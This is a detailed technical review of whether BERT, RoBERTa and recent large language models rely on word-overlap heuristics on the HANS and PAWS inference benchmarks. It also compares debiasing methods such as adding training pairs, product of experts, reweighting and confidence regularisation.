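Even with up to 20 epochs of training, BERT-base accepted valid subsequences only about 5 points more often than invalid ones. Multi-task learning greatly improved its results on lexical overlap but not on subsequences. RoBERTa-base did better, with a difference of about 28 points, but still made many errors. In the HEX experiments, accuracy on subsequences stayed between 50.0% and 52.8% at all 14 settings.

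The likely reason is again the shortage of counterexamples. Of the 727 counterexamples that Tu and colleagues counted, 85% belong to the lexical overlap type, which leaves about 110 for the other two heuristics. More epochs cannot make up for constructions that the data barely contains. The constituent scores are higher than the subsequence scores, as they were for BERT in 2019, even though every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model may follow a general heuristic but make exceptions for special cases.

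None of the studies reports a subsequence score for RoBERTa-large, but its overall HANS score of 77% to 82% allows a rough estimate. If it scored 96% on lexical overlap, as in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, it would have averaged between about 68% and 75% on the subsequence and constituent heuristics. Its high score on lexical overlap therefore doesn't show that it had solved the other two.

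### Longer training and trapped runs

Juneja and colleagues concluded from three-epoch runs on QQP that some runs stay trapped in one region of the loss surface. Those runs were too short to show the later improvement seen on HANS, so the conclusion may only seem to conflict with the benefit of longer training.

Both findings could also hold for the same set of runs, because an average can rise while a few runs do not improve. In the 100-run MNLI study, 12% of the models were in the weaker region. At that rate, the probability that five runs would include no such model is $0.88^5\approx0.53$. Bandel and colleagues' medians of six runs would not reveal one or two such models.

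A trapped model might also improve without leaving its region. When Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two models from the weaker region, the loss on lexical overlap pairs fell well below that of either model, although accuracy did not consistently rise. The region therefore contains solutions with lower loss on these pairs than ordinary training reached.

The one-epoch models appear to be snapshots from six-epoch runs in which the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell steadily. The six-epoch models had therefore seen the data more often and also finished training with much smaller adjustments, and either difference could have affected the results.

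To settle this, researchers would need to train many models on MNLI for 10 to 20 epochs and track each run's region and its accuracy on both halves of HANS for each heuristic. If the weaker runs caught up, that would show they had been trapped only temporarily. If the average rose but those runs stayed behind, longer training would help most models but not guarantee a good one.

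## Do today's large language models still use it?

Some recent models still rely on the heuristic, but a limited search in late 2026 found no HANS or PAWS results for the strongest models of that time, so it remains open whether they do too. In the newest result for a fine-tuned model, from 2026, Llama 3.1 8B rejected only 42.3% of the invalid hypotheses in HANS. GPT-4 did much better in 2024 when prompted without examples, rejecting every invalid hypothesis in the lexical overlap part of the test but only 73.5% of those in the subsequence part.

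Models that generate text can do NLI without fine-tuning. A researcher describes the task in a prompt and may also ask the model to reason step by step or include a few solved examples. Including examples is called in-context learning. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

### Fine-tuning against prompting, 2021 to 2023

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found signs that fine-tuning introduces the heuristic into a model that had mostly avoided it. They used RoBERTa-large, an encoder, in the fill-in-the-blank format that Rajaee and colleagues used with BERT, where the answer is "yes", "maybe" or "no". Before any NLI training, the model scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. After training on 512 examples per label, its score rose to 84.3% on MNLI but fell to 54.8% on HANS. On the lexical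 overlap pairs, its median accuracy reached 100% when the hypothesis followed from the premise and fell below 10% when it didn't.

Training for more or fewer epochs gave similar results, so Utama and colleagues attribute the change to the number of examples. They describe fine-tuning as destroying useful knowledge from pretraining. That knowledge was modest, since 62.6% is not far above chance and the model could barely do the task before fine-tuning.

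If fine-tuning causes the problem, in-context learning might avoid it, and several studies reported that in-context learning generalised better. But they tended to compare models of very different sizes, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and RoBERTa-large (about 350 million). *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to the same OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The researchers gave each method 16 examples and repeated the experiment with ten different samples. They tested the NLI models only on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

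Fine-tuned models generally did as well as or better than prompted models of the same size. Fine-tuned models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters averaged 8 to 12 points more on HANS than prompted ones. At 30 billion parameters, the two methods were level when the examples came from MNLI, and prompting was 2 points ahead when they came from RTE. When prompted with MNLI examples, only the largest model did well on HANS, and in only four of ten runs.

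These averages use the checkpoint that scored best on in-distribution data in each fine-tuning run. Choosing by HANS score instead made fine-tuning look better, especially for smaller models, but that requires labelled examples of the failure under study. A few would be enough, since in one experiment accuracy on 50 random HANS examples had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy on the full set.

Mosbach and colleagues also found that larger models improved on HANS when trained on more examples, whereas Utama and colleagues had found that more examples made RoBERTa-large worse. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to RoBERTa-large's size. Their paraphrase experiments provide no evidence either way, because only 10 of 70 models fine-tuned on QQP beat the majority-class baseline on QQP itself.

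### Models fine-tuned since 2025

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.7% on MNLI, 98.9% on the entailed HANS pairs and 42.3% on the non-entailed ones. The model therefore accepted 57.7% of the invalid hypotheses, compared with 84 to 96% for BERT in 2019, depending on the heuristic. It has over 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base but still showed the same bias toward predicting entailment, though less strongly.

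This is a single result, and it doesn't separate subsequences from the other two heuristics. It also isn't evidence about prompting, because even the method that Gao and colleagues call "Prompt" is a form of fine-tuning that adds a sentence of guidance before each training example.

Boglioni and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, a small set of added weights. Their prompt gave the premise, then "Question:" and the hypothesis, then "Yes or No?" The model had to answer "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise. These are the averages over three runs for the largest model in each family after training on MNLI:

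| Model | Training pairs | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 32 | 68.2% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 64 | 82.9% | 57.5% | 48.7% |
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 128 | 89.0% | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 32 | 70.6% | 55.0% | 58.8% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 64 | 82.5% | 60.4% | 64.2% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 128 | 87.4% | 61.5% | 66.9% |

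Unlike with RoBERTa-large, more training data did not lower the HANS average, but the gains were small compared with those on MNLI. These scores are weak evidence about the heuristic, because Boglioni and colleagues do not report the two halves of HANS separately.

The labels also complicate comparisons. Boglioni and colleagues removed MNLI's neutral pairs, so their models learned to tell entailment from contradiction. Many invalid HANS hypotheses are neutral rather than contradictory. For example, "The senator near the lawyer danced" neither entails nor contradicts "The lawyer danced", and a model trained to answer "No" only to contradictions might reasonably answer "Yes". *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) takes the more usual approach with Llama-2-7B, training on all three labels and merging neutral and contradiction only for HANS. The choice may matter less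 than it seems, since Mosbach and colleagues tried both approaches and got very similar results.

### Prompting without examples

The most detailed results for prompted models come from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024). They drew 3,000 pairs from HANS for each heuristic, half with entailed hypotheses, and tested eight models with four kinds of prompt. They later added two Llama 3 models with two of the prompts. The table shows results for subsequences, with accuracy on valid hypotheses before accuracy on invalid ones.

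| Model | No examples | Three MNLI examples | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.8% / 73.5% | 91.3% / 71.3% | 98.0% / 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.6% / 58.3% | 91.3% / 23.3% | 65.3% / 59.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 88.6% / 48.6% | 94.0% / 37.0% | 65.9% / 56.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.9% / 73.9% | 73.3% / 57.7% | 83.7% / 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 99.7% / 6.0% | 87.3% / 12.4% | 52.5% / 56.8% |
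| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 61.6% / 53.8% | 99.8% / 3.1% | 69.6% / 44.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 88.3% / 48.3% | – | 46.9% / 75.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 99.7% / 39.9% | – | 93.9% / 58.2% |

Without examples, GPT-4 rejected all of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses, 80.0% of the invalid constituent ones and 73.5% of the invalid subsequence ones. Subsequences were also BERT's weakest type, although most of the other models did worse on constituents. GPT-4's subsequence score is close to the 77% that crowdworkers averaged on invalid hypotheses across all of HANS. But the crowdworkers did no better on valid hypotheses, whereas GPT-4 scored 22 points higher on them, a gap the heuristic would produce.

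Llama 2 13B behaved almost exactly like BERT, even though it wasn't fine-tuned on MNLI for this test, so leaving out fine-tuning is not enough to avoid the failure. Some of these models may have been trained on NLI data earlier, however, so the result doesn't show that the heuristic can arise without labelled pairs.

A comparison with Gao and colleagues' result suggests that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to answer "entailment" but leaves it about equally able to tell valid hypotheses from invalid ones. Averaged over the three heuristics, the prompted Llama 3 8B accepted 83.9% of the valid hypotheses and 40.8% of the invalid ones, a difference of 43 points. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98.9% and 57.7%, a difference of 41 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different releases of Llama and didn't coordinate their prompts or samples.

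In paraphrase detection, all eight models did worse on PAWS than on QQP. GPT-4 fell from 73.7% to 64.2%, GPT-3.5-Turbo from 81.2% to 74.3% and Gemini-Pro from 75.9% to 47.4%. Yuan and colleagues report that the models answered "duplicate" more often on PAWS, as the lexical overlap heuristic predicts, but do not give accuracy for each label. GPT-4 also scored lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo on ordinary QQP pairs, so part of its low PAWS score may come from applying a different criterion for duplicate questions.

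### What a few examples do

Adding three random MNLI pairs to the prompt made some models much worse at rejecting invalid subsequences. Llama 2 70B's rejection rate fell from 53.8% to 3.1% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 58.3% to 23.3%, while GPT-4's hardly changed.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models pick up biases from the examples. But the models are very unlikely to have learned the overlap heuristic from them the way BERT does. Only about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs have complete overlap, so fewer than one in fifty sets of three examples would contain such a pair. More likely, the examples made the models readier to answer "entailment" in general. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave that answer for about 50% of the subsequence pairs without examples and 84% with them.

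Examples taken from HANS itself worked better. With these, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 81.7% on valid subsequences and 56.3% on invalid ones. The average of the two was 69.0%, up from 58.5% with no examples, and the averages for the other two heuristics also rose. Yuan and colleagues conclude that even similar examples leave the model worse off than no examples. That is true for invalid subsequences, where accuracy fell by two points, but not for the averages.

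### Reasoning step by step

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on invalid subsequences for five of the eight models in the table. For several models, it mainly reduced the number of "entailment" answers, though Yuan and colleagues conclude that such prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts.

Llama 3 8B shows the problem most clearly. Its accuracy on invalid subsequences rose from 48.3% to 75.7%, but its accuracy on valid ones fell from 88.3% to 46.9%. Using the earlier measure of discrimination, $D=a+b-1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies on valid and invalid hypotheses, the change is

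$$0.883+0.483-1=0.366\quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.469+0.757-1=0.226.$$

Yuan and colleagues give Llama 2 13B as an example of the benefit, since changing the prompt raised its accuracy on invalid constituents by 40.9 points. But the same change lowered its accuracy on valid constituents by 42.0 points. The model followed the heuristic less, but it was also worse at the task and no better at telling valid constituents from invalid ones.

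Some models did get better at telling valid hypotheses from invalid ones. On subsequences, $D$ rose from 0.40 to 0.52 for Llama 3 70B and from 0.32 to 0.47 for Mistral-7B. GPT-4's accuracy on invalid constituent hypotheses rose from 80.0% to 94.0%, while its accuracy on valid ones fell by less than a percentage point. But its $D$ on subsequences fell from 0.69 to 0.59 because it accepted more of the invalid hypotheses after reasoning about them.

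The heuristic sometimes appears explicitly in a model's written reasoning. Gemini-Pro had to judge whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "The professor recommended the bankers". Ignoring the structure of the first sentence, it wrote that the hypothesis restated the same idea, called the two statements syntactically identical, and answered "entailment". In another case, a model misread "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as saying that the doctors believed the managers had introduced the bankers, which wrongly makes "the managers introduced the bankers" a clause.

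Such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its answer, but they show that a model can produce several steps of analysis without identifying who made the recommendation. When asked for their confidence under this prompt, the models rarely gave a figure below 60%, even on tests where their accuracy was much lower.

### GPT-4o in 2025

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports the newest HANS score that the search found for a closed model. GPT-4o, prompted without examples and with randomness turned off, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Adding five random examples to the prompt gave similar results. The 82% is an average over both labels, but it limits how far GPT-4o can have followed the heuristics. Even if the model got every valid hypothesis right, it must have rejected about 64% of the invalid ones.

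This score is about the same as a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large achieved in 2021, and below the average of about 90% that Yuan and colleagues' figures imply for the older GPT-4. The lower score does not necessarily mean that the newer model is worse at the task, since the two studies used different prompts and Yuan and colleagues tested only a sample of HANS.

In the same experiment, adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS accuracy to 87% but lowered its MNLI accuracy to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made GPT-4o answer "non-entailment" more often. This helped on HANS, which is full of misleadingly similar pairs, but hurt on the ordinary pairs in MNLI. A higher HANS score can therefore reflect a bias toward "non-entailment" rather than better inference.

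### A public test with thirty templates

HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019, and generative models train on enormous amounts of web text. A model may have seen the test pairs with their labels, or papers that explain how the pairs were designed, which researchers call contamination.

HANS is especially vulnerable to contamination because it has only thirty templates. BERT reached 100% on it after training on similar examples, so a model can benefit from learning which label goes with each template, without memorising the test pairs. Swapping the nouns to make new sentences would therefore not give a clean test. A capable model might also recognise the style of these short sentences about senators, lawyers and bankers, and answer more carefully than it would with ordinary text.

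Boglioni and colleagues used two published detection methods to look for contamination in OPT and OLMo2. The results were inconclusive in most cases, but they suggested that the models had not simply memorised the test sets, which would have made the task trivial. Searching OLMo2's training data directly was harder than the researchers had expected, even though the data is open.

Contamination is a much bigger concern for high scores than for low ones. Exposure to labelled HANS pairs should make a model reject more invalid hypotheses, so it probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 accepts a quarter of the invalid subsequences or why Llama 3.1 8B accepts more than half of the invalid hypotheses overall. GPT-4's perfect score on invalid lexical overlap pairs may reflect either a grasp of word order or familiarity with the templates. Its 64.2% on PAWS, which also depends on word order, isn't enough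 to tell which, because PAWS sentences are longer and more complex.

Despite these doubts, researchers still commonly use HANS. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026), for example, uses it to test models trained on MNLI.

### Newer material

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on NLI pairs that involve metaphors and estimated word overlap from the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. Models tended to do worse on datasets with less overlap and longer sentences, and the paper suggests that high overlap may explain their strong results on metaphorical pairs. The lower performance on datasets with less overlap resembles BERT's difficulty with valid hypotheses that share few words with the premise. The evidence is only a correlation, and sentence length varied along with overlap.

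*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) examines whether models rely on the structure of a sentence or on what sounds plausible. Its title contains a clause nested inside a noun phrase, so the reader has to work out that the cat did the chasing. Like "The senator near the lawyer danced", such sentences require a model to match verbs with subjects that aren't always next to them.

The paper tested Gemini and DeepSeek models on six levels of difficulty. With its thinking mode off, Gemini scored between 40.9% and 100% at the first level and between 6.2% and 54.6% at the sixth, depending on the type of question and whether the content was plausible. DeepSeek scored between 63.5% and 99.6% at the first level and between 16.8% and 56.0% at the sixth. The paper also includes reasoning in which Gemini makes mistakes by relying on meaning instead of structure. These failures show that newer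 models can still lose track of who did what, but they are not evidence of the overlap heuristics, since a model that misreads nested clauses isn't necessarily accepting a hypothesis because its words appear in the premise.

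## Can different training data or a different objective prevent it?

Different training data and different objectives can both weaken the heuristic, but neither has eliminated it on sentences unlike those in the extra training data. Adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI brought BERT to 100% on HANS, but BERT still failed on some constructions missing from the added pairs. Objectives that discourage reliance on word overlap need no new data, and they raised BERT's average accuracy on HANS subsequence examples from about 53% to 66%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%. Some of the apparent gains come from models rejecting more hypotheses of every kind, including valid ones.

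### Adding pairs like those in the test

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS templates, equal to about 8% of MNLI, and retrained their four models on the combined data. BERT solved HANS, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. ESIM's MNLI score also held steady, but SPINN's fell from 67.0% to 63.9% and the Decomposable Attention model's from 72.4% to 66.0%.

A perfect score could mean that BERT had learned to use grammar, or only that it had learned which label goes with each template. To find out, the researchers ran five more experiments. Each left six templates out of the extra data and tested the models on those six. These are BERT's results on the subsequence templates:

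| Construction left out | Correct answer | MNLI only | MNLI and the other 24 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP/S | Non-entailment | 2% | 10% |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | Non-entailment | 6% | 39% |
| Relative clause on subject | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| MV/RR | Non-entailment | 0% | 7% |
| NP/Z | Non-entailment | 10% | 57% |
| Two joined subjects | Entailment | 98% | 38% |
| Adjective | Entailment | 100% | 100% |
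| Object removed | Entailment | 100% | 94% |
| Relative clause on object | Entailment | 99% | 99% |
| Prepositional phrase on object | Entailment | 100% | 98% |

BERT's average accuracy on the five invalid constructions rose from 4% to 41%, so it had learned something that applied beyond the templates it saw. The improvement was very uneven, though, and accuracy on one valid construction fell sharply. BERT now rejected most inferences like the one from "The actor and the professor shouted" to "The professor shouted". The extra data still contained invalid inferences like the one from "The managers near the scientist shouted" to "The scientist shouted", which may have taught BERT to reject any hypothesis that begins at the second noun of the premise.

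The clearest sign of template learning is that BERT gave all passives whichever label passives had in the extra data. It got 0% of valid passives right after training on only invalid ones, such as inferring "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers", and 0% of invalid passives right after training on only valid ones. BERT had accepted every valid passive before the extra training, so the invalid examples replaced its errors on invalid passives with errors on valid ones.

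Similarly, when the extra data contained no clauses after words like "unless" or "because", BERT correctly rejected all the "unless" clauses but wrongly rejected 97% of the "because" clauses. It did much better with adverbs, scoring 84% on sentences with words like "probably" and 96% on those with words like "certainly".

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparative sentences that Dasgupta and colleagues wrote in 2018. In one example, the premise says that a famous and arrogant cat is not more nasty than a certain dog, and the hypothesis reverses the two animals. HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. After training on all thirty HANS templates, BERT's accuracy on the invalid hypotheses rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It still accepted every valid hypothesis, so a general tendency to reject hypotheses can't explain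 the gain. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the extra training pairs helped more with short sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

### A few hundred inverted sentences

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) made their extra training pairs from MNLI's own sentences, which look less like the test. They wanted to know whether BERT's pretrained representations lack the necessary grammatical information or whether MNLI provides too little training signal for BERT to use it. If MNLI is the problem, a few examples of one construction should improve results on several others.

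Their most successful method took a hypothesis from MNLI, discarded its premise, and paired the sentence with a copy that had the subject and object swapped. For example, the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with the non-entailed hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". A program made these pairs, so some sentences were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"). Some non-entailment labels were also doubtful, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer.

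The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 inverted pairs and trained 15 BERT models with each amount. The column for no extra pairs shows averages for the 100 models from the earlier study of variation between runs.

| HANS pairs | No extra pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, valid | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Lexical overlap, invalid | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Subsequence, valid | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
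| Subsequence, invalid | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent, valid | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Constituent, invalid | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

Adding 405 pairs to the training data, about 0.1% of MNLI, raised BERT's accuracy on subject-object swaps in HANS from 19% to 100%. The largest set also improved accuracy on constructions absent from the extra pairs. On invalid lexical overlap pairs, accuracy rose from 33% to 83% for relative clauses and from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases. For lexical overlap, the discrimination measure $D$ rose from 0.24 to 0.50. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout. BERT evidently had some of the grammar already and needed only a small amount of extra data to use it.

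Little of this carried over to subsequences. With 405 pairs, accuracy on invalid subsequences rose by 20 points, but accuracy on valid ones fell by 15, so $D$ rose only from 0.04 to 0.09. BERT's accuracy on NP/S rose from 2% to 50% with the largest set, but BERT also became worse at accepting valid hypotheses that stop partway through the premise. Its accuracy on pairs like "The authors called the judges near the doctor" and "The authors called the judges" fell from 100% to 79%. Min and colleagues suggest that further progress on subsequences may require extra examples of subsequences.

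Passives remained difficult too. After training on 1,215 passive sentences, BERT rejected only 1% of the invalid passives in HANS, compared with 13% after training on inversions. Min and colleagues suggest that the word "by" was an easy cue, so the model learned to use word order only when "by" was present. They also suggest that BERT may not have learned passives well enough in pretraining for a small set of added examples to help.

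### Training on less of MNLI

Researchers can also leave out some of the pairs that support the heuristic instead of adding counterexamples. *Generalization in NLI* sorted MNLI's training pairs by how confident a model was in the correct label during training. RoBERTa-large first trained on some of the easy pairs and then on a growing number of hard ones, where its confidence had been consistently low. After training on about 25% of MNLI, it did well on both HANS and MNLI. Adding another 13% of MNLI eliminated the gain on HANS.

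The researchers found no such subset for BERT-base, even though they sorted the pairs separately for each model. They suggest that the right subset is hard to find because MNLI contains so little evidence against its shortcuts. The method also requires stopping at the right point, which could not be determined from an MNLI score.

### Training beside a deliberately weak model

Another family of methods keeps all of MNLI but changes how much the model learns from each pair. It starts with a *bias model*, a small model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier with five features. Three were whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, and what share of them do. The other two measured how similar in meaning the words in the two sentences were. If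 this classifier gets a pair right with high confidence, the main model could probably get it right with the shortcut too.

In the method called *product of experts*, both models contribute to the prediction during training. Let $p_i$ be the main model's probabilities for pair $i$ and $b_i$ the bias model's. The combined prediction is

$$\hat p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i+\log b_i),$$

which is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The loss depends on $\hat p_i$, but only the main model's weights change. After training, the researchers discard the bias model and test the main model alone.

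To see what this does, let $z_{ik}$ be the main model's score for label $k$ before it converts its scores to probabilities, and let $y_i$ be the correct label. The gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial z_{ik}}=\hat p_{ik}-\mathbf{1}[k=y_i],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same formula with $p_{ik}$ in place of $\hat p_{ik}$. A negative gradient raises the score and a positive one lowers it.

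"Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails its subsequence "Tourists helped the lawyer". Suppose the bias model has learned the base rate for MNLI pairs of this type, 270 entailments out of 284, and gives "entailment" a probability of 0.951, while the main model gives each label one-third. The combined prediction is then the same as the bias model's. In ordinary training, the gradient for "entailment" would be $0.333-1=-0.667$. With product of experts it is $0.951-1=-0.049$, less than a thirteenth of the size. The main model therefore learns little from this pair, because the bias model already predicts the label.

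A counterexample has the opposite effect. For "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced", the gradient for "entailment" grows from 0.333 to 0.951. Over all 284 pairs, the gradients for "entailment" add up to

$$270(-0.667)+14(0.333)\approx-175$$

in ordinary training, a strong push towards the heuristic. With product of experts, the sum is

$$270(-0.049)+14(0.951)\approx0.$$

Training therefore no longer pushes the main model to predict "entailment" just because the hypothesis is a subsequence. But the model still has only 14 pairs of this type from which to learn when a subsequence is not entailed.

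He, Zha and Wang derived the same effect for their version of the method, DRiFt, in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. The gradient is zero when the bias model is certain and right, and training proceeds as usual when the bias model has no preference. They also point out that the main model gets no gradient if the shortcut is right on every training pair. The objective can therefore give counterexamples more weight only if the training data contains some.

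### Smaller weights and softer targets

*Example reweighting* is simpler. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$w_i=1-b_{i,y_i},$$

where $b_{i,y_i}$ is the bias model's probability for the correct label. In the example above, the tourist pair would get a weight of 0.049. If the bias model divides its remaining probability equally between "neutral" and "contradiction", the senator pair would get a weight of about 0.975.

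Clark and colleagues also tried *learned-mixin*, which multiplies $\log b_i$ by a number that the main model computes for each pair. Training can then use the bias model's prediction only for pairs where it is likely to be reliable. In some experiments, though, this number fell close to zero, so the bias model had little effect and training became almost ordinary again. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty that is lower when the bias model's contribution favours one label, and called this version Learned-Mixin +H.

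These methods can lower accuracy on ordinary data because the model learns less from pairs that the shortcut gets right. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed *confidence regularisation*, which continues to use such pairs but discourages the model from being too sure about them. First, they fine-tune an ordinary BERT model, the teacher. If $t_{ij}$ is its probability for label $j$ and $\beta_i=b_{i,y_i}$, the main model trains to reproduce the softened probabilities

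$$s_{ij}=\frac{t_{ij}^{\,1-\beta_i}}{\sum_k t_{ik}^{\,1-\beta_i}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives the tourist pair probabilities of 0.98 for "entailment" and 0.01 for each of the other labels. With $\beta_i=0.951$, the targets become about 0.39, 0.31 and 0.31, so "entailment" is still the most likely label, but by a small margin. For the senator pair, $\beta_i$ is near zero and the teacher's probabilities hardly change.

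This may cause problems with counterexamples, because the main model learns from the teacher's answers, not the original labels. If the teacher wrongly predicts "entailment" for the senator pair, the main model learns to repeat the error.

The teacher also helps in a way unrelated to overlap. When Utama and colleagues trained the main model on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. The full method reached 69.1%, so about 40% of its gain would probably have occurred without any information about the heuristic.

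### When nobody has described the shortcut

People had to know about word overlap before they could build any of these bias models. Later methods replace the handmade features with a model that is weak in some other way, assuming it will learn the easiest patterns first.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) first trains a shallow model to identify suspicious examples, then gives those examples less weight when training the main model. It reports gains as large as those of methods that use knowledge of a particular bias.

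*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a main model in a product of experts with a weak model. On HANS, the weak model relied heavily on word overlap, even though the method did not specify overlap as a bias. The main model did much better on HANS examples where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, and slightly worse on MNLI. Adding some of the ordinary loss back into training is meant to limit the drop on MNLI.

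A separate weak model may not be necessary. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) built the bias model from the main model's own shallow representations and trained the two together. They report results that are competitive with other methods on three tasks and significantly better on two of them.

A weak model can learn useful patterns as well as shortcuts. *Learning from others' mistakes* suggests that the weak model had learned useful information on another dataset, and that removing all of it might be a mistake. The same risk applies to overlap, because a model needs to match words to reject an invalid hypothesis.

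### Scores by heuristic

The next table compares the main methods, all applied to BERT-base. HANS accuracies are averages over valid and invalid hypotheses. Each group of rows has its own baseline because ordinary BERT scored differently in each study.

| Study | Training | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.1% | 56% | 52% | 57% | 55% |
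| | 30,000 HANS-like pairs added | 84.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Min and colleagues | Ordinary | 84% | 62% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| | 405 inverted pairs added | 84% | 74% | 55% | 60% | 63% |
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2% | 72.7% | 53.7% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| | Reweighting | 83.5% | 72.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.5% | 66.2% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 75.5% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
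| | Learned-Mixin +H | 84.0% | 78.5% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 66.2% |
| He and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5% | 52% | 50% | 53% | 52% |
| | DRiFt, overlap features | 81.7% | 75% | 61% | 70% | 69% |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.6% | 72.4% | 52.7% | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | about 73% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| | Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

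The HANS figures for He and colleagues are approximate, because they reported F1 scores instead of accuracies. Each heuristic has equal numbers of valid and invalid pairs, so the accuracies on them, $a$ and $b$, follow from the two F1 scores:

$$F_{\text{entailed}}=\frac{2a}{2+a-b},\qquad F_{\text{non-entailed}}=\frac{2b}{2+b-a}.$$

For subsequences, DRiFt's F1 scores of 71.2% and 41.2% correspond to accuracies of about 96% on valid hypotheses and 27% on invalid ones. Min and colleagues list these F1 scores as accuracies in their comparison of methods, which makes DRiFt look better at rejecting invalid subsequences than it was. They also list Clark and colleagues' reweighting scores under the name Learned-Mixin +H.

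Product of experts, reweighting and confidence regularisation each raised subsequence accuracy by 11 to 14 points, far more than inverted sentences did. Learned-mixin improved accuracy on lexical overlap cases but barely changed it on subsequence cases. Of the first three methods, only confidence regularisation did not lower MNLI accuracy.

### Rejecting too much

An average can hide a model that has swapped one kind of error for another. These are Clark and colleagues' BERT results with the two labels separated:

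| Training | Lexical overlap, valid / invalid | $D$ in points | Subsequence, valid / invalid | $D$ in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% / 49.0% | 45.3 | 99.6% / 7.9% | 7.5 |
| Reweighting | 67.9% / 77.4% | 45.4 | 84.3% / 44.9% | 29.2 |
| Product of experts | 53.7% / 81.3% | 35.0 | 69.5% / 62.9% | 32.4 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 92.0% / 65.0% | 57.0 | 98.2% / 13.3% | 11.5 |

On subsequence pairs, product of experts made BERT better at telling valid hypotheses from invalid ones, raising $D$ from 7.5 points to 32.4, although it also made BERT reject 30% of the valid hypotheses. On lexical overlap pairs, the same model rejected nearly half of the valid hypotheses and became worse at telling the two kinds apart. Reweighting changed which label BERT favoured on lexical overlap pairs but did not improve discrimination.

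Clark and colleagues found a possible cause by adding artificial clues to MNLI. If the main model can detect when the bias model is likely to be wrong, it learns to cancel out the bias model's contribution, and this correction remains after the bias model is removed. In one experiment, the clue pointed to a random label, so an unbiased model would have assigned that label a probability of 33%. The product-of-experts model assigned it 22.5%, so it had learned a bias against that label. Learned-mixin assigned it 34.5%.

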